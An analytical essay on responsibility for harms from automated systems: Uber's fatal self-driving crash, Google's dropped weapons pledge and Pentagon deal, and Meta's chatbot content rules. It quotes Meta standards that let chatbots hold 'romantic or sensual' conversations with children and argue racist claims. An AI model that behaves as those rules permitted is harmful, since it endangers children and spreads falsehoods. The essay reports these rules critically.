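Uber told the NTSB that it suppressed braking because of false alarms. A car that brakes hard for a plastic bag endangers the vehicles behind it. Of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in self-driving mode, 25 were rear-end collisions by other vehicles, though the count does not show how many followed a sudden stop. The pause applied only in an emergency, which Uber defined as one that needed braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 70 per cent of the force of gravity, or braking that built up very abruptly. The engineers faced the same trade-off between missed dangers and false alarms as the owner of the invented filter.

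A second rule is harder to defend. If the hardest permitted braking could not prevent a collision, the software did not use it to make the collision less severe. The NTSB accepted that a brief pause might be technically reasonable, but criticised Uber for combining it with this rule. The worry about false alarms does little to justify the rule, since the software had already spent a second checking for them.

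The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. Fortune (2019), drawing on early findings, reported that Uber disabled automatic braking to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". The NTSB's final report says instead that Uber switched off the factory system because Volvo's radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes had no way to prioritize one set of commands over the other.

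Finally, Uber cut the crew in each car from two people to one. Until the autumn of 2017, one person watched the road and the other recorded the software's mistakes on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier, and it gave both jobs to the driver. This let Uber put more cars on the road with the same staff.

### How the settings worked together

Removing the pause alone might have changed little, because Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that with that limit, a car that began braking 1.2 seconds before impact would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph. Volvo's system would have started only slightly earlier, 1.4 seconds before impact, but it could brake harder. When Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked, its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10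 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real result might have been worse. Thatcham Research, a British test centre, got broadly similar results with a real car and a dummy.

The ethical limit in this case was how much risk Uber could impose on people who happened to be on the road. Nobody seems to have written it down as a single figure, and it depended on how the safeguards worked together. Uber could accept software that was poor at predicting where people would walk because the car had emergency braking, and it could delay that braking by a second because there was an operator. With both of those in place, it could
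turn off the factory system. It could also remove the second operator because the tablet had made the first one's job easier. Each decision relied on a safeguard that another decision had weakened, and in the end all of them depended on one person watching the road for hours.

Two of these decisions, switching off Volvo's braking and removing the second operator, took away existing protection, and Uber made both changes quietly. Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test, so Uber did not have to persuade a state reviewer. People in Tempe had no notice of what the cars would do in an emergency, and an observant pedestrian could at most have noticed that the passenger seat was empty.

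### Who was held to account

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures to prevent their inattention, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight and the fact that Herzberg, who had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood, crossed the road outside a crosswalk.

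Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, passed the criminal case to Yavapai County because their office had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). The Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" in a letter that gave no reasons and did not mention Uber's engineers. She sent the case back and recommended that an expert work out what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

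Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the Arizona State Law Journal. Almost three years later she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as reported in NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023). Uber had settled with Herzberg's family long before.

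### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this pattern a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame when a complex automated system fails, even though she had limited control over it. This protects the technology and its builder's reputation rather than the operator. Elish drew the idea from earlier accidents, including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. She argued that public accounts of both accidents concentrated on the operators' errors and neglected the design that had helped to produce them.

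Vasquez fits the description in some ways. People are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, and they get worse at it as the machine improves. Researchers call this *automation complacency*, and the NTSB cites studies of it going back decades. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode. Uber rarely reviewed the video from the camera that faced her, and it had removed the colleague whose presence might have kept her off her phone.

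But she had more control than the phrase "limited control" suggests. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, which she knew was against the rules, and she spent about a third of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether it is reasonable to expect a backup driver to respond instantly. The NTSB's analysis suggests that she didn't need to, because an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to react, without any help from the car.

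So it was fair to blame Vasquez. Elish's idea is still useful, because a prosecution can be fair to the defendant and still leave out most of what went wrong. Once a court has convicted the operator, there is less pressure to ask why the car detected someone 5.6 seconds before the crash but did nothing until it was too late.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

Some philosophers would say that the prosecutors did not overlook anyone, because there may be nobody to blame when a learning machine causes harm. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that we normally hold a machine's maker or user responsible because one of them can predict and control what it does. The maker of a learning machine gives up part of this control, since the machine's behaviour comes to depend on its experience as well as its programmers' instructions. If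 nobody could have predicted or controlled what the machine did, it would be unfair to blame anyone. Matthias thought that society must either stop using such machines or accept a gap that its traditional ideas about responsibility cannot close.

Robert Sparrow, in his 2007 article *Killer Robots*, reached a similar result by ruling out each party who might be blamed. He imagined an autonomous weapon that decides for itself to kill enemy soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers did not make that decision and may even have warned the army that the weapon could choose wrongly. The commander who sent it did not choose the target either, and the more independent the weapon is, the less fair it is to blame him. Punishing the machine makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons, because a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held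 responsible for the deaths in it.

In the Uber case, the software's labels are the best candidate for a responsibility gap. No engineer decided that the software should classify Herzberg as a vehicle, then a bicycle, then something unknown, and probably none could have predicted that sequence. But this argument doesn't cover what the software did with the labels. People decided that it should discard an object's earlier positions, wait one second and leave Volvo's braking off. They could have predicted the effect of those decisions by reading their own specifications.

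The argument also requires more foresight than Thompson does, since he requires only that someone should have expected mistakes of that kind. Uber did expect its software to make mistakes, which is why it put a person in the car. Matthias could rightly reply that knowing a system will sometimes fail is not the same as controlling when it does, but a designer can still control how fast the car is going and what else is there to stop it.

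### Too many people responsible

Sven Nyholm argues that an automated car works in collaboration with humans who supervise it and can change it, so responsibility should rest with those humans. John Danaher accepts that there are gaps in responsibility but thinks some are welcome, because they spare people the burden of terrible choices. His argument would be little comfort to Herzberg's family, and choosing between a smoother ride and a pedestrian's safety was hardly a terrible choice of that kind.

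The philosopher Maximilian Kiener makes the most direct challenge in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), where he argues that AI produces an abundance of responsible people. By responsibility he means *answerability*, which is when others can properly ask a person to explain and justify what she did. In his view, a person is answerable for a harm, even if she did nothing wrong, when she caused or contributed to it and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that type.

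Kiener builds his argument on the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a careful lorry driver who, through bad luck, runs over a child. The driver isn't to blame, but if he said that the death had nothing to do with him, he would wrong the parents a second time. According to Kiener, he owes them an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care. The reason he had to protect the child becomes a reason to do the next best thing, which includes answering for the death.

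Many people can contribute to a death caused by a self-driving car. Kiener lists software engineers, who must build in enough fail-safes; testers, who must try unusual situations; interface designers, who must make sure users can tell what the system is doing; and executives, who must not put commercial goals before safety. If each contributed to a death, each is answerable for the whole of it, although a larger contribution may create a stronger duty to answer. Someone who built a faulty backup that was never used is not answerable for the death, because she did not contribute to it.

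Kiener admits that an abundance of responsibility creates a problem. Nobody can call hundreds of people to account after every crash, but picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. He suggests that people can ease this problem by volunteering to take responsibility, since it is not unjust to question someone who has offered to answer. The prosecution of Vasquez shows why arbitrary selection matters. There was good reason to single her out, given what she was doing, but holding only her to account was arbitrary.

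A defender of the gap can object that owing an explanation is not the same as deserving blame, so even if a hundred people must answer for a death, there may still be nobody to blame. Kiener replies that once people reliably answer for what they did, it is unclear why we would also need blame, except where their answers reveal a fault. This is convincing for pure accidents, because if everyone took proper care, it is not a defect that nobody is to blame. It is less convincing for companies, whose employees have lawyers and every reason to say that they did their best. Explanations are most useful when someone has the power to check them. The NTSB, for example, checked Vasquez's claim that she had been using the tablet against data showing that she had not.

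### What the engineers could have known

Under Kiener's conditions, the Uber engineers who designed the path prediction and the pause should answer for their choices, because they had a duty to guard against hitting pedestrians and those choices contributed to Herzberg's death. Whether any of them is also blameworthy depends on their control, their knowledge and whether they had a reasonable alternative. Their knowledge is the hardest to establish, because the NTSB does not name the engineers.

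The engineers who worked on path prediction should have known that people cross roads away from crosswalks. Uber's own operator training used motorised dummies to simulate this, and several operators told investigators that they had met jaywalkers. By the time of the crash, Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The effect of changing labels may have been harder to spot, but it is not unusual for someone to push a bicycle, and engineers could have looked for the effect in recorded drives.

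The people who chose the pause knew that in a real emergency the car would do nothing for a second. Their defence would be that an alert operator was there to act. Whether they were entitled to rely on that depends on facts from another part of the company. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine. The managers of the test programme had evidence that operators did not always watch the road, but an engineer who worked on braking may never have heard about it. If she had chosen the pause when each car carried two people, removing the second person would have made her setting more dangerous even though the code stayed the same.

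Ignorance was a weaker excuse for switching off Volvo's braking, because the purpose of that braking was obvious. Uber's engineers could say that the two systems were incompatible, but they had alternatives. After the crash they changed the frequency of their own radar and worked out with Volvo which system should have priority, and by December 2018 both systems were running together. They also removed the pause, which Uber reported caused no increase in false alarms at its new top speed of 25 mph. This suggests that slower testing would have made the original trade-off much easier. Solutions are easier to see after a death, but Uber did not need hindsight to know that it could drive more slowly until the system worked.

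The managers who removed the second operator had the weakest excuse. The NTSB had already linked a fatal 2016 crash in Florida to a driver's overreliance on automation. Other developers kept two people in their cars, and GM's Cruise still did in November 2019, when Fortune (2019) reported on the NTSB's findings. The news site The Information later reported that Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operations, had emailed executives and lawyers days before Uber's crash to say that the cars were having too many accidents and that the company should go back to two operators. The NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote that the sequence of events was "predictable except for the exact time and place".

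Someone could have predicted the danger by comparing the settings with what Uber knew about its operators, but the company had given nobody that job. It had no safety division, and its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, doubled as safety manager. An engineer could truthfully say that she had checked her own setting and assumed someone else was checking how it worked with the others. That is a good partial excuse for a junior engineer but a poor one for the executives who ran the division, because they decided which jobs existed.

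## Google's weapons pledge: complicity when a promise is withdrawn

The engineers who built Uber's braking software knew it was for cars on public roads. An engineer who joined Google in 2019 to work on image recognition had less reason to think about weapons, because the company had promised in writing not to design or deploy AI for them. Google removed that promise in February 2025. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini, its main family of AI models, on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". By then the engineer might have left or might still have been maintaining the same code.

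Philosophers discuss cases like the Google engineer's as *complicity*, which means sharing responsibility for a wrong that others carry out, by contributing to it or taking part in it. Her case needs such a theory in a way that Liang's did not, because he knowingly joined a deception, while she joined Google before it withdrew its weapons pledge.

### Project Maven and the promise

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to label objects of interest in drone surveillance footage for human analysts. Google supplied engineering help as well as open-source software, according to ICRAC's *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers*, written by researchers who oppose autonomous weapons. The news site Gizmodo revealed the contract in March 2018, and a month later thousands of employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. It opened by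 saying that Google "should not be in the business of war" (IT-Online, *Google workers protest Pentagon deal*, 2018). The signers wanted Google to cancel Maven and to adopt and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. They also wrote that "we cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties" (Software Ethics Casebook, *April 2018 Open Letter*).

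Castelino (2018) reports in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* that about 4,000 people signed and a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. In June 2018 it published its AI Principles, which listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons, other technologies meant mainly to injure people or to "directly facilitate injury", and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms".

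This was less than the employees had asked for. Google said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The wording was also ambiguous. Software that labels vehicles in drone footage injures nobody by itself, and whether it "directly" facilitates injury depends on what the analysts do next, so the pledge may not have ruled out even Project Maven. Google called the principles "concrete standards" but also announced a "willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time". It did not say who could withdraw the pledge or how.

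Still, an employee in 2019 had some reason to believe in the pledge. In October 2018 Google stayed out of the bidding for JEDI, a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract. According to Scientific American's *Antiwar Movement Spreads among Tech Workers*, Google said it lacked the necessary security clearances and could not be sure that the work would fit its AI Principles. This was the best evidence staff had that the pledge cost Google anything, but it was weak, because the missing clearances might have been enough on their own to keep Google out.

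### How the pledge disappeared

On 4 February 2025 Google announced new principles in a blog post, *Responsible AI*, by James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. The post gives several reasons for the update: AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology, governments and standards bodies had published frameworks that companies could share, and there was a global competition for leadership in AI. Manyika and Hassabis believed that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

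In the new text, Google promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025). Google removed the list of excluded applications. The blog post does not mention weapons or surveillance, so a reader had to compare the old and new principles to learn that Google had dropped the pledge. The change was half-quiet, because Google announced that it was revising the principles and explained why, but did not say that it was lifting this limit. Its remark about national security is the closest it came to giving a reason for lifting it.

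Turner (2026), in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, says that Hassabis later assured staff that the principles had not changed. Alex Turner worked on AI safety at the laboratory and campaigned against the Pentagon agreement before resigning in June 2026, so his account is partisan, but anyone can check this claim against the published texts. Both versions let Google go ahead if it judges that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks. The 2018 version limited that test with a ban on weapons, which the 2025 version removed. Turner objects that nobody can violate a principle of "I'll decide when I see it". A company can violate it by deciding dishonestly, but outsiders will rarely be able to tell.

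### The Pentagon agreement

In April 2026, more than 600 Google employees, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents, asked Pichai to refuse all classified military work. They argued that harmful uses on a classified network "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them", according to News India Times' *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon*. Financial Express' *We call on you, Sundar* (2026) quotes their view that "our proximity to this technology creates a responsibility" to prevent its most dangerous uses.

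Google signed the agreement anyway. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that it says the technology "is not intended for" and "should not be used for" mass surveillance within the United States or autonomous weapons that humans do not properly control. Legal experts told her that these phrases do not bind the Pentagon. One of them, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, also read the contract as requiring Google to remove a technical safeguard if it blocks a lawful use that the government wants. If he is right, an engineer at Google could one day be told to loosen a filter for reasons she is not cleared to know.

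A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues did not know about the agreement, because Google had never clearly told them. The researcher said, "Suddenly, the things I've pushed to improve might be used in very ...".

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, and Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher, resigned over the military work in October 2026. Other staff organised, and on 12 November two unions asked the UK's Central Arbitration Committee, which settles disputes over union recognition, to clear the way for a ballot of about 1,000 DeepMind staff. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) includes the company's reply that it had listened to both supporters and opponents of a union and had "acted in good faith from the outset".

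Nobody has shown that Gemini has helped to kill anyone. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* notes that the reporting does not show that Google's models independently select targets. This is only mildly reassuring, because the public would probably not find out if they did.

### The case for defence work

A person can be complicit only in a wrong, so if the military uses of Gemini are justified, Google's engineers are not complicit. Google's argument about democracies is serious, because most people think that a democratic state may defend itself, and somebody has to make what it defends itself with. Cameron Chell, who runs the drone maker Draganfly, more bluntly told Dennis (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineers Quit Over Military AI*, that America's adversaries are developing AI as fast as they can and that it would be "absolutely irresponsible for us not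 to push the limits". Chell has a financial interest in selling drones, but there is some truth in his other observation, that Google's staff can afford their scruples because of the salaries they earn from AI.

Pentagon officials say that "all lawful uses" gives them flexibility within American law and military procedure. A defender could add that the government should decide how to use force, because voters can remove it but not Google's board. When Anthropic insisted on limits for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and told military contractors to stop using its products. Google's executives therefore signed under pressure, which makes them somewhat less blameworthy.

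These arguments make a good case for working with the armed forces, but a much weaker one for doing so on these terms. Turner points out that a company can accept everything Google says about authoritarian rivals and still supply AI for missile defence but not for unsupervised targeting. He had drafted 25 pages of contract language along those lines, and he says Hassabis passed it to policy staff who never evaluated it. The appeal to the law is also weaker than it looks, because surveillance law predates these models. According to the experts Nolan consulted, the government can legally buy personal data from brokers and use AI to assemble it into detailed profiles of citizens.

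Google tells its critics that it follows "a consistent process" for reviewing public-sector contracts. Turner concedes that the process sometimes works, since Google apparently stopped bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review. But reviewers can stop a drone contract because they can see what it is for. Under an agreement that covers any lawful purpose, the Pentagon does not have to ask Google about each use.

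### Three employees and an invented strike

Suppose a military unit uses a Google model to pick targets from video and gives an officer four seconds to approve each one. The model mistakes a family's van for a missile carrier, the officer approves, and the strike kills everyone inside. Even a firm believer in military AI would call this wrong, because the officer's approval was a formality.

Three people have some connection with the model. The *leaver* wrote its vehicle-recognition code in 2020, while the pledge was in force, and left Google in 2023. The *maintainer* took over that code, knows about the Pentagon agreement and still works at Google. The *drafter* helped to write the pledge in 2018 and used to quote it to recruits. She now works on maps, and Google didn't consult her before removing the pledge.

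### Kutz on taking part

The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), starts from the bombing of Dresden. In February 1945 roughly 800 British bombers set fire to the city in one night, American bombers followed the next day, and up to 25,000 people died. The firestorm was so large that the same people would have died if any one crew had stayed home. So if people are responsible only for the difference they make, no airman was responsible, although together they destroyed a city.

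Kutz thinks this conclusion is absurd and rejects the assumption behind it. His *complicity principle* holds that a person is accountable for what others do when she intentionally participates in the wrong they do or the harm they cause. She is accountable for what the group does together, regardless of how much difference she makes. To participate, she only has to intend to do her part in a shared project, even if she doesn't want the result. A navigator who hated the raid but plotted the course took part in it.

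Under this principle, the engineer who left is not accountable for the strike. Her code helped cause it, but she had joined a project to build general-purpose AI at a company that had ruled out weapons. The pledge was part of that project's description, and she left before Google changed it. The person who drafted the pledge is not accountable either, because she had been trying to keep the company out of weapons work.

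The maintainer's complicity is harder to judge. She clearly takes part in what Google does, and Google supplies the military, so if it is wrong to supply AI without enforceable limits, she shares in that wrong even if a colleague would otherwise have fixed the same bugs. But the navigator belonged to the force that bombed Dresden, whereas the maintainer is more like a mechanic at a factory that makes engines for both bombers and buses, and it is doubtful that she and the officer who approved the strike are acting together. Her part would be clearer if she loosened a filter because the Pentagon had asked Google to, since she would then be carrying out part of the military's plan.

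Kutz's principle also applies very widely. If working for Google is enough to take part in what Google does, then the people who run its payroll are accountable too. Kutz can reply that the fitting response varies with a person's role, and that a bereaved family may resent a pilot more than a clerk. This is sensible, but it mostly leaves open how accountable each person is. John Gardner, another legal philosopher, objected in 2007 that Kutz was wrong to leave out causation, because accomplices make a difference to what the main wrongdoer does. Some cases support Gardner. If someone leaves out a ladder for a burglar, and the burglar doesn't notice it and climbs in another way, that person has tried to help but has not helped. Similarly, if the unit that ordered the strike had used different software to recognise vehicles, it would be odd to hold the maintainer accountable for those deaths.

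### Lepora and Goodin on degrees of complicity

Chiara Lepora, a doctor who worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin wanted an account of complicity that allows for degrees. One of the main cases in their book *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) is the refugee camps in Zaire after the Rwandan genocide of 1994. Leaders of the genocide controlled the camps and diverted aid, so the agencies that kept refugees alive were also helping killers to regroup. Lepora and Goodin think the aid workers were complicit, even though they did not share the killers' purpose, because they contributed voluntarily and knew, or should have known, what they were contributing to. Staying might still have been right. Lepora and Goodin call the blame *pro tanto*, meaning that it counts against an act but other considerations can outweigh it.

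Their formula for this blame is:

**Blameworthiness = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)**

BF is how bad the main wrong is. RF is the contributor's responsibility for her own act, which depends on how voluntary it was and on what she knew or should have known. CF is the size of her contribution, including how central it was, how close it was to the wrong, and whether she could have reversed it. SP is how far she shared the wrongdoer's purpose. The values below are invented and run from 0 to 1.

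| Person | RF | BF | CF | SP | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaver | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.036 |
| Maintainer | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.126 |
| Drafter | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.009 |

The leaver contributed twice as much as the maintainer, because she wrote the code and the maintainer only keeps it working. She still gets less than a third of the blame, since she had good reason to think Google would not sell it for targeting. The drafter contributed a little, because her pledge attracted engineers who improved the model. Her responsibility factor is slightly higher than the leaver's because she knew how easily the company could rewrite the pledge.

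The result depends on what the leaver could have foreseen. Suppose that by 2022 she had heard executives discussing military contracts and expected Google to drop the pledge. If that raises her responsibility factor to 0.4, her result becomes 0.144, slightly more than the maintainer's. She would still not be complicit under Kutz's principle, because she never meant to take part in military work. Lepora and Goodin have the better answer, because someone who expects a promise to lapse and keeps building cannot later use the promise as an excuse.

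Nobody has units for the formula's factors, so the table can show which facts matter but not how much. Shared purpose (SP) also has too large an effect. If the maintainer were keen on fast targeting with hardly any human check, and SP rose to 0.5, her result would rise from 0.126 to 0.476 for the same work. This is partly because the second product has no badness factor, so enthusiasm adds as much blame for a trivial wrong as for a massacre, unless whoever sets SP allows for the difference.

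Secrecy also complicates the question of blame, because the maintainer will never learn about the van, and under the formula ignorance reduces blame. But she knows that the agreement prevents her from finding out, and she can judge the general risk. Turner writes that "a blindfold does not absolve responsibility", and this applies even more to Google's executives, because they accepted the terms that keep everyone at the company from finding out.

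Liguori's resignation shows how much the two accounts can differ. She worked on routing power through electrical grids, so her contribution to any military use was close to zero, and the formula would give her almost no blame. She still felt implicated. HR NEWS, in *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*, quotes her as saying that she could not talk about AI that benefits humanity while "our company was complicit in a genocide". She meant Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with the Israeli government. A United Nations commission of inquiry has accused Israel of genocide, which Israel denies, and Google denies that its technology is being used to harm civilians. Her word "our" fits Kutz's account because she was thinking about the company she belonged to, and very little about the effect of her own work.

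### What people owe for past work

Blame for a piece of work should depend on what its author could have known at the time. Google's decision in 2025 therefore cannot make the former employee blameworthy for code she wrote in 2020. If it could, nobody could build anything useful without risking blame, since a later owner can use almost any tool to do harm.

The decision can still give her new duties. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the effort to build an atomic bomb because he feared that Germany would build one first. He left Los Alamos at the end of 1944, after learning that Germany had given up its bomb project. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki the following August. Rotblat had known he was working on a weapon, which makes his position worse than the leaver's, but few people would blame him as much as they would blame those who stayed after the original reason had gone.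 He then spent decades campaigning against nuclear weapons. He seems to have treated his past work as a reason to act, whether or not he was guilty of anything.

An engineer who leaves has more modest duties. She cannot take her code back, but she knows its weak points better than most people. If she learns that the military may be using it on grainy night footage, and she never tested it on such footage, she should warn Google and perhaps say so publicly if she lawfully can. She does not have to spend her life tracking how all her code is used.

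The maintainer cannot defend her work by pointing to the promise under which she joined, because each update she ships is a new decision, made with what she knows now. She can reasonably take some time to find out what the agreement says, which Google has made difficult, and she may want to object before deciding whether to leave. Liguori stayed for about a year after she began organising colleagues against the military contracts. An employee who says she is still finding out after three years has probably decided to stay.

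### What the author of a pledge owes

Both theories assign the drafter little blame, and they are right about the strike. But neither accounts for her having invited people to rely on the pledge. Some recruits may have turned down other jobs because of what she told them. Although she did not break the promise, she had vouched for it, so when Google withdrew it without saying so plainly, she owed those people at least a clear message that Google had dropped it.

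She could also have written the 2018 principles better. They named the excluded uses but set no conditions for removing them. Under the framework Turner proposed, dissolving the review body would have required advance notice and disclosure of its unresolved findings, and any decision to overrule it would have had to appear in a yearly report to AI staff. He says he wanted to ensure that nobody could weaken it as quietly as Google had weakened its principles. Whoever writes an ethical limit knows the company may later want to change it, and can easily include a rule at the start that requires the company to announce the change.

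People who make a pledge in their own name are more tightly bound. In 2018 Google DeepMind signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Hassabis and Jeff Dean, later Google's chief scientist, signed it too. After the Pentagon agreement, Turner argued that signers had three honest options: explain publicly how staying was consistent with the pledge, say they no longer held it, or quit. Dean had left by August 2026, though Turner acknowledges that no public information links his departure to the agreement.

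Turner goes further and says that staying and continuing to improve Gemini looks a lot like supporting autonomous weapons, which is less certain. The pledge covers only weapons that kill without human control, and the DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan said that current models are too large and slow to run on something like a drone. A signer could reasonably believe that her work does not yet support such weapons. But she should say so, because although Google could drop its own promise by editing a web page, the edit did not release anyone from a personal promise.

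## Meta's chatbot rules: approval by many people

An engineer at Google could say that nobody asked her before the company dropped its weapons pledge. At Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, several departments approved the rules for its chatbots. The rules included a passage about children that Meta disowned after a reporter asked about it.

### What the rules allowed

On 14 August 2025 Reuters published details of "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages. It set out which answers staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots. According to the report, also published in Dawn as *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), the document allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to comment on how attractive a child was. One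 sample of acceptable wording was a gushing compliment to a shirtless eight-year-old.

The document also set limits. Chatbots could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable, and *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* quotes a line forbidding them to describe sexual actions to a child in roleplay. So someone had considered what the limits should be. The rules were lenient on other subjects too. A chatbot could argue that black people are less intelligent than white people, or invent a story about a living person's health if it added that the story was false. The document stated that its standards did not necessarily describe ideal answers, but this caveat does little good if graders mark the answers as acceptable.

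According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. Its spokesman Andy Stone called the passages about children "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said the company had removed them. He said Meta prohibited sexualised roleplay between adults and minors but had enforced the ban inconsistently. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters asked about, and it declined to release the new version, so outsiders could not verify the correction.

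Meta revised the rules after a Reuters reporter asked about them. A letter from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey charged that Meta did not do so until Reuters made the rules public, which was wrong about the timing but right that the pressure came from outside. Attorneys general from 42 states and two territories also wrote to Meta and 12 other AI companies. Quartz's *Attorneys general tell AI companies to protect kids* quotes their view that conduct unlawful for humans "is not excusable simply because it is done by a machine". Meta cannot appeal to a responsibility gap here, because people wrote the rules and other people approved them.

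Stone's word "erroneous" is hard to reconcile with the list of approvers. The passage included sample sentences and a boundary, which makes it harder to explain as an error that slipped into a long document. Each approver either read the passage and accepted it or approved the document without reading all of it.

### Who decided

Some evidence about the decisions behind Meta's chatbots comes from a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes a filing that the court made public in January 2026, which cites internal emails and messages. In January 2024, around the time Meta was releasing the chatbots, its head of child safety policy, Ravi Sinha, objected to letting adults create romantic characters under 18. He did not think such a product was "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis,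 the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block it.

On that point Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, seems to have sided with them. According to a February message, he thought that adults should not have romantic under-18 characters, and that chatbots should not have explicit conversations with at least the younger teenagers. But according to the summary of a 20 February meeting, he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to frame its approach around choice and "non-censorship". In March an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls" and that the generative AI group's leaders had pushed back, "stating Mark decision". Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, thought the approach to sexualised companions was unwise and asked in an email whether Meta wanted its products to be known for this.

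Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents the filing cites. The message about parental controls is one employee's account of what managers said he had decided. Stone accused Torrez of cherry-picking and said that even these documents showed Zuckerberg ordering limits. The messages are limited evidence, but they support Stone on explicit content and Torrez on parental controls.

They do not show who wrote the "romantic or sensual" passage. Its wording fits the position that the February message attributes to Zuckerberg, since a ban on explicit talk leaves room for romance. But a lawyer worried about obscenity might have drawn the line in the same place.

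Meta removed teenagers' access to AI companions in January 2026 while it worked on a new version. The courts have not settled who was to blame for the old one. A New Mexico jury set a penalty of $375 million that March, but Claims Journal (2026) says the case was about online predators. In August Meta agreed to pay other states up to $17 billion over claims about addictive design and children's data, which it denies. The main terms listed in NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) cover matters such as time limits, notifications and feeds, but not chatbots. Whitford and Miller (2026), in *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement*, quote Colorado's attorney general as saying that chatbots "pose a comparable concern", which suggests that the states see them as a problem they have yet to deal with.

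### What a signature means

People who approve the same document may mean different things by it. A lawyer may mean only that she sees no serious legal risk, and an engineer may mean that his team can train a model to follow the rules. Someone from public policy may mean that the company could defend the rules to a politician. None of them has said that it is right for a chatbot to flirt with a child. But if the form records only "approved", each can assume from the other names that somebody has checked whether it is right.

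Approvers can reasonably rely on colleagues up to a point, since a lawyer cannot check training code and a company in which everyone rechecked everything would never release a product. Relying on a colleague is fair if the question is part of that colleague's job, the colleague knows more about it, and the approver has some reason to think the colleague has looked at it. Meta had a chief ethicist, so the other approvers had somebody to rely on. But nobody needs training in ethics to see what is wrong with this passage. Relying on the ethicist would be a better excuse for approving a rule about how much to tell a 15-year-old about eating disorders, which a thoughtful person without that training could easily get wrong.

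The chief ethicist had less reason than the other approvers to leave the question to someone else. How much blame that implies depends on which pages the ethicist read and whether those pages already contained the passage, and the public doesn't know either of these things.

Reviewers who rely on each other can also weaken the review. Suppose four people review a document that contains one bad passage, and a careful reader has a 70 per cent chance of noticing it. (The figures are invented.) If all four read carefully and independently, the chance that they all miss it is 0.3⁴, or less than 1 per cent. If each skims, assuming the others are being careful, and has only a 20 per cent chance of noticing it, the chance that all four miss it is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. One careful reader working alone would miss it 30 per cent of the time, so approval by four people can be a weaker check than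 approval by one, even though it looks stronger. The assumption that others are being careful is common. Psychologists have studied it in bystanders, and product managers describe it in their own work on AI.

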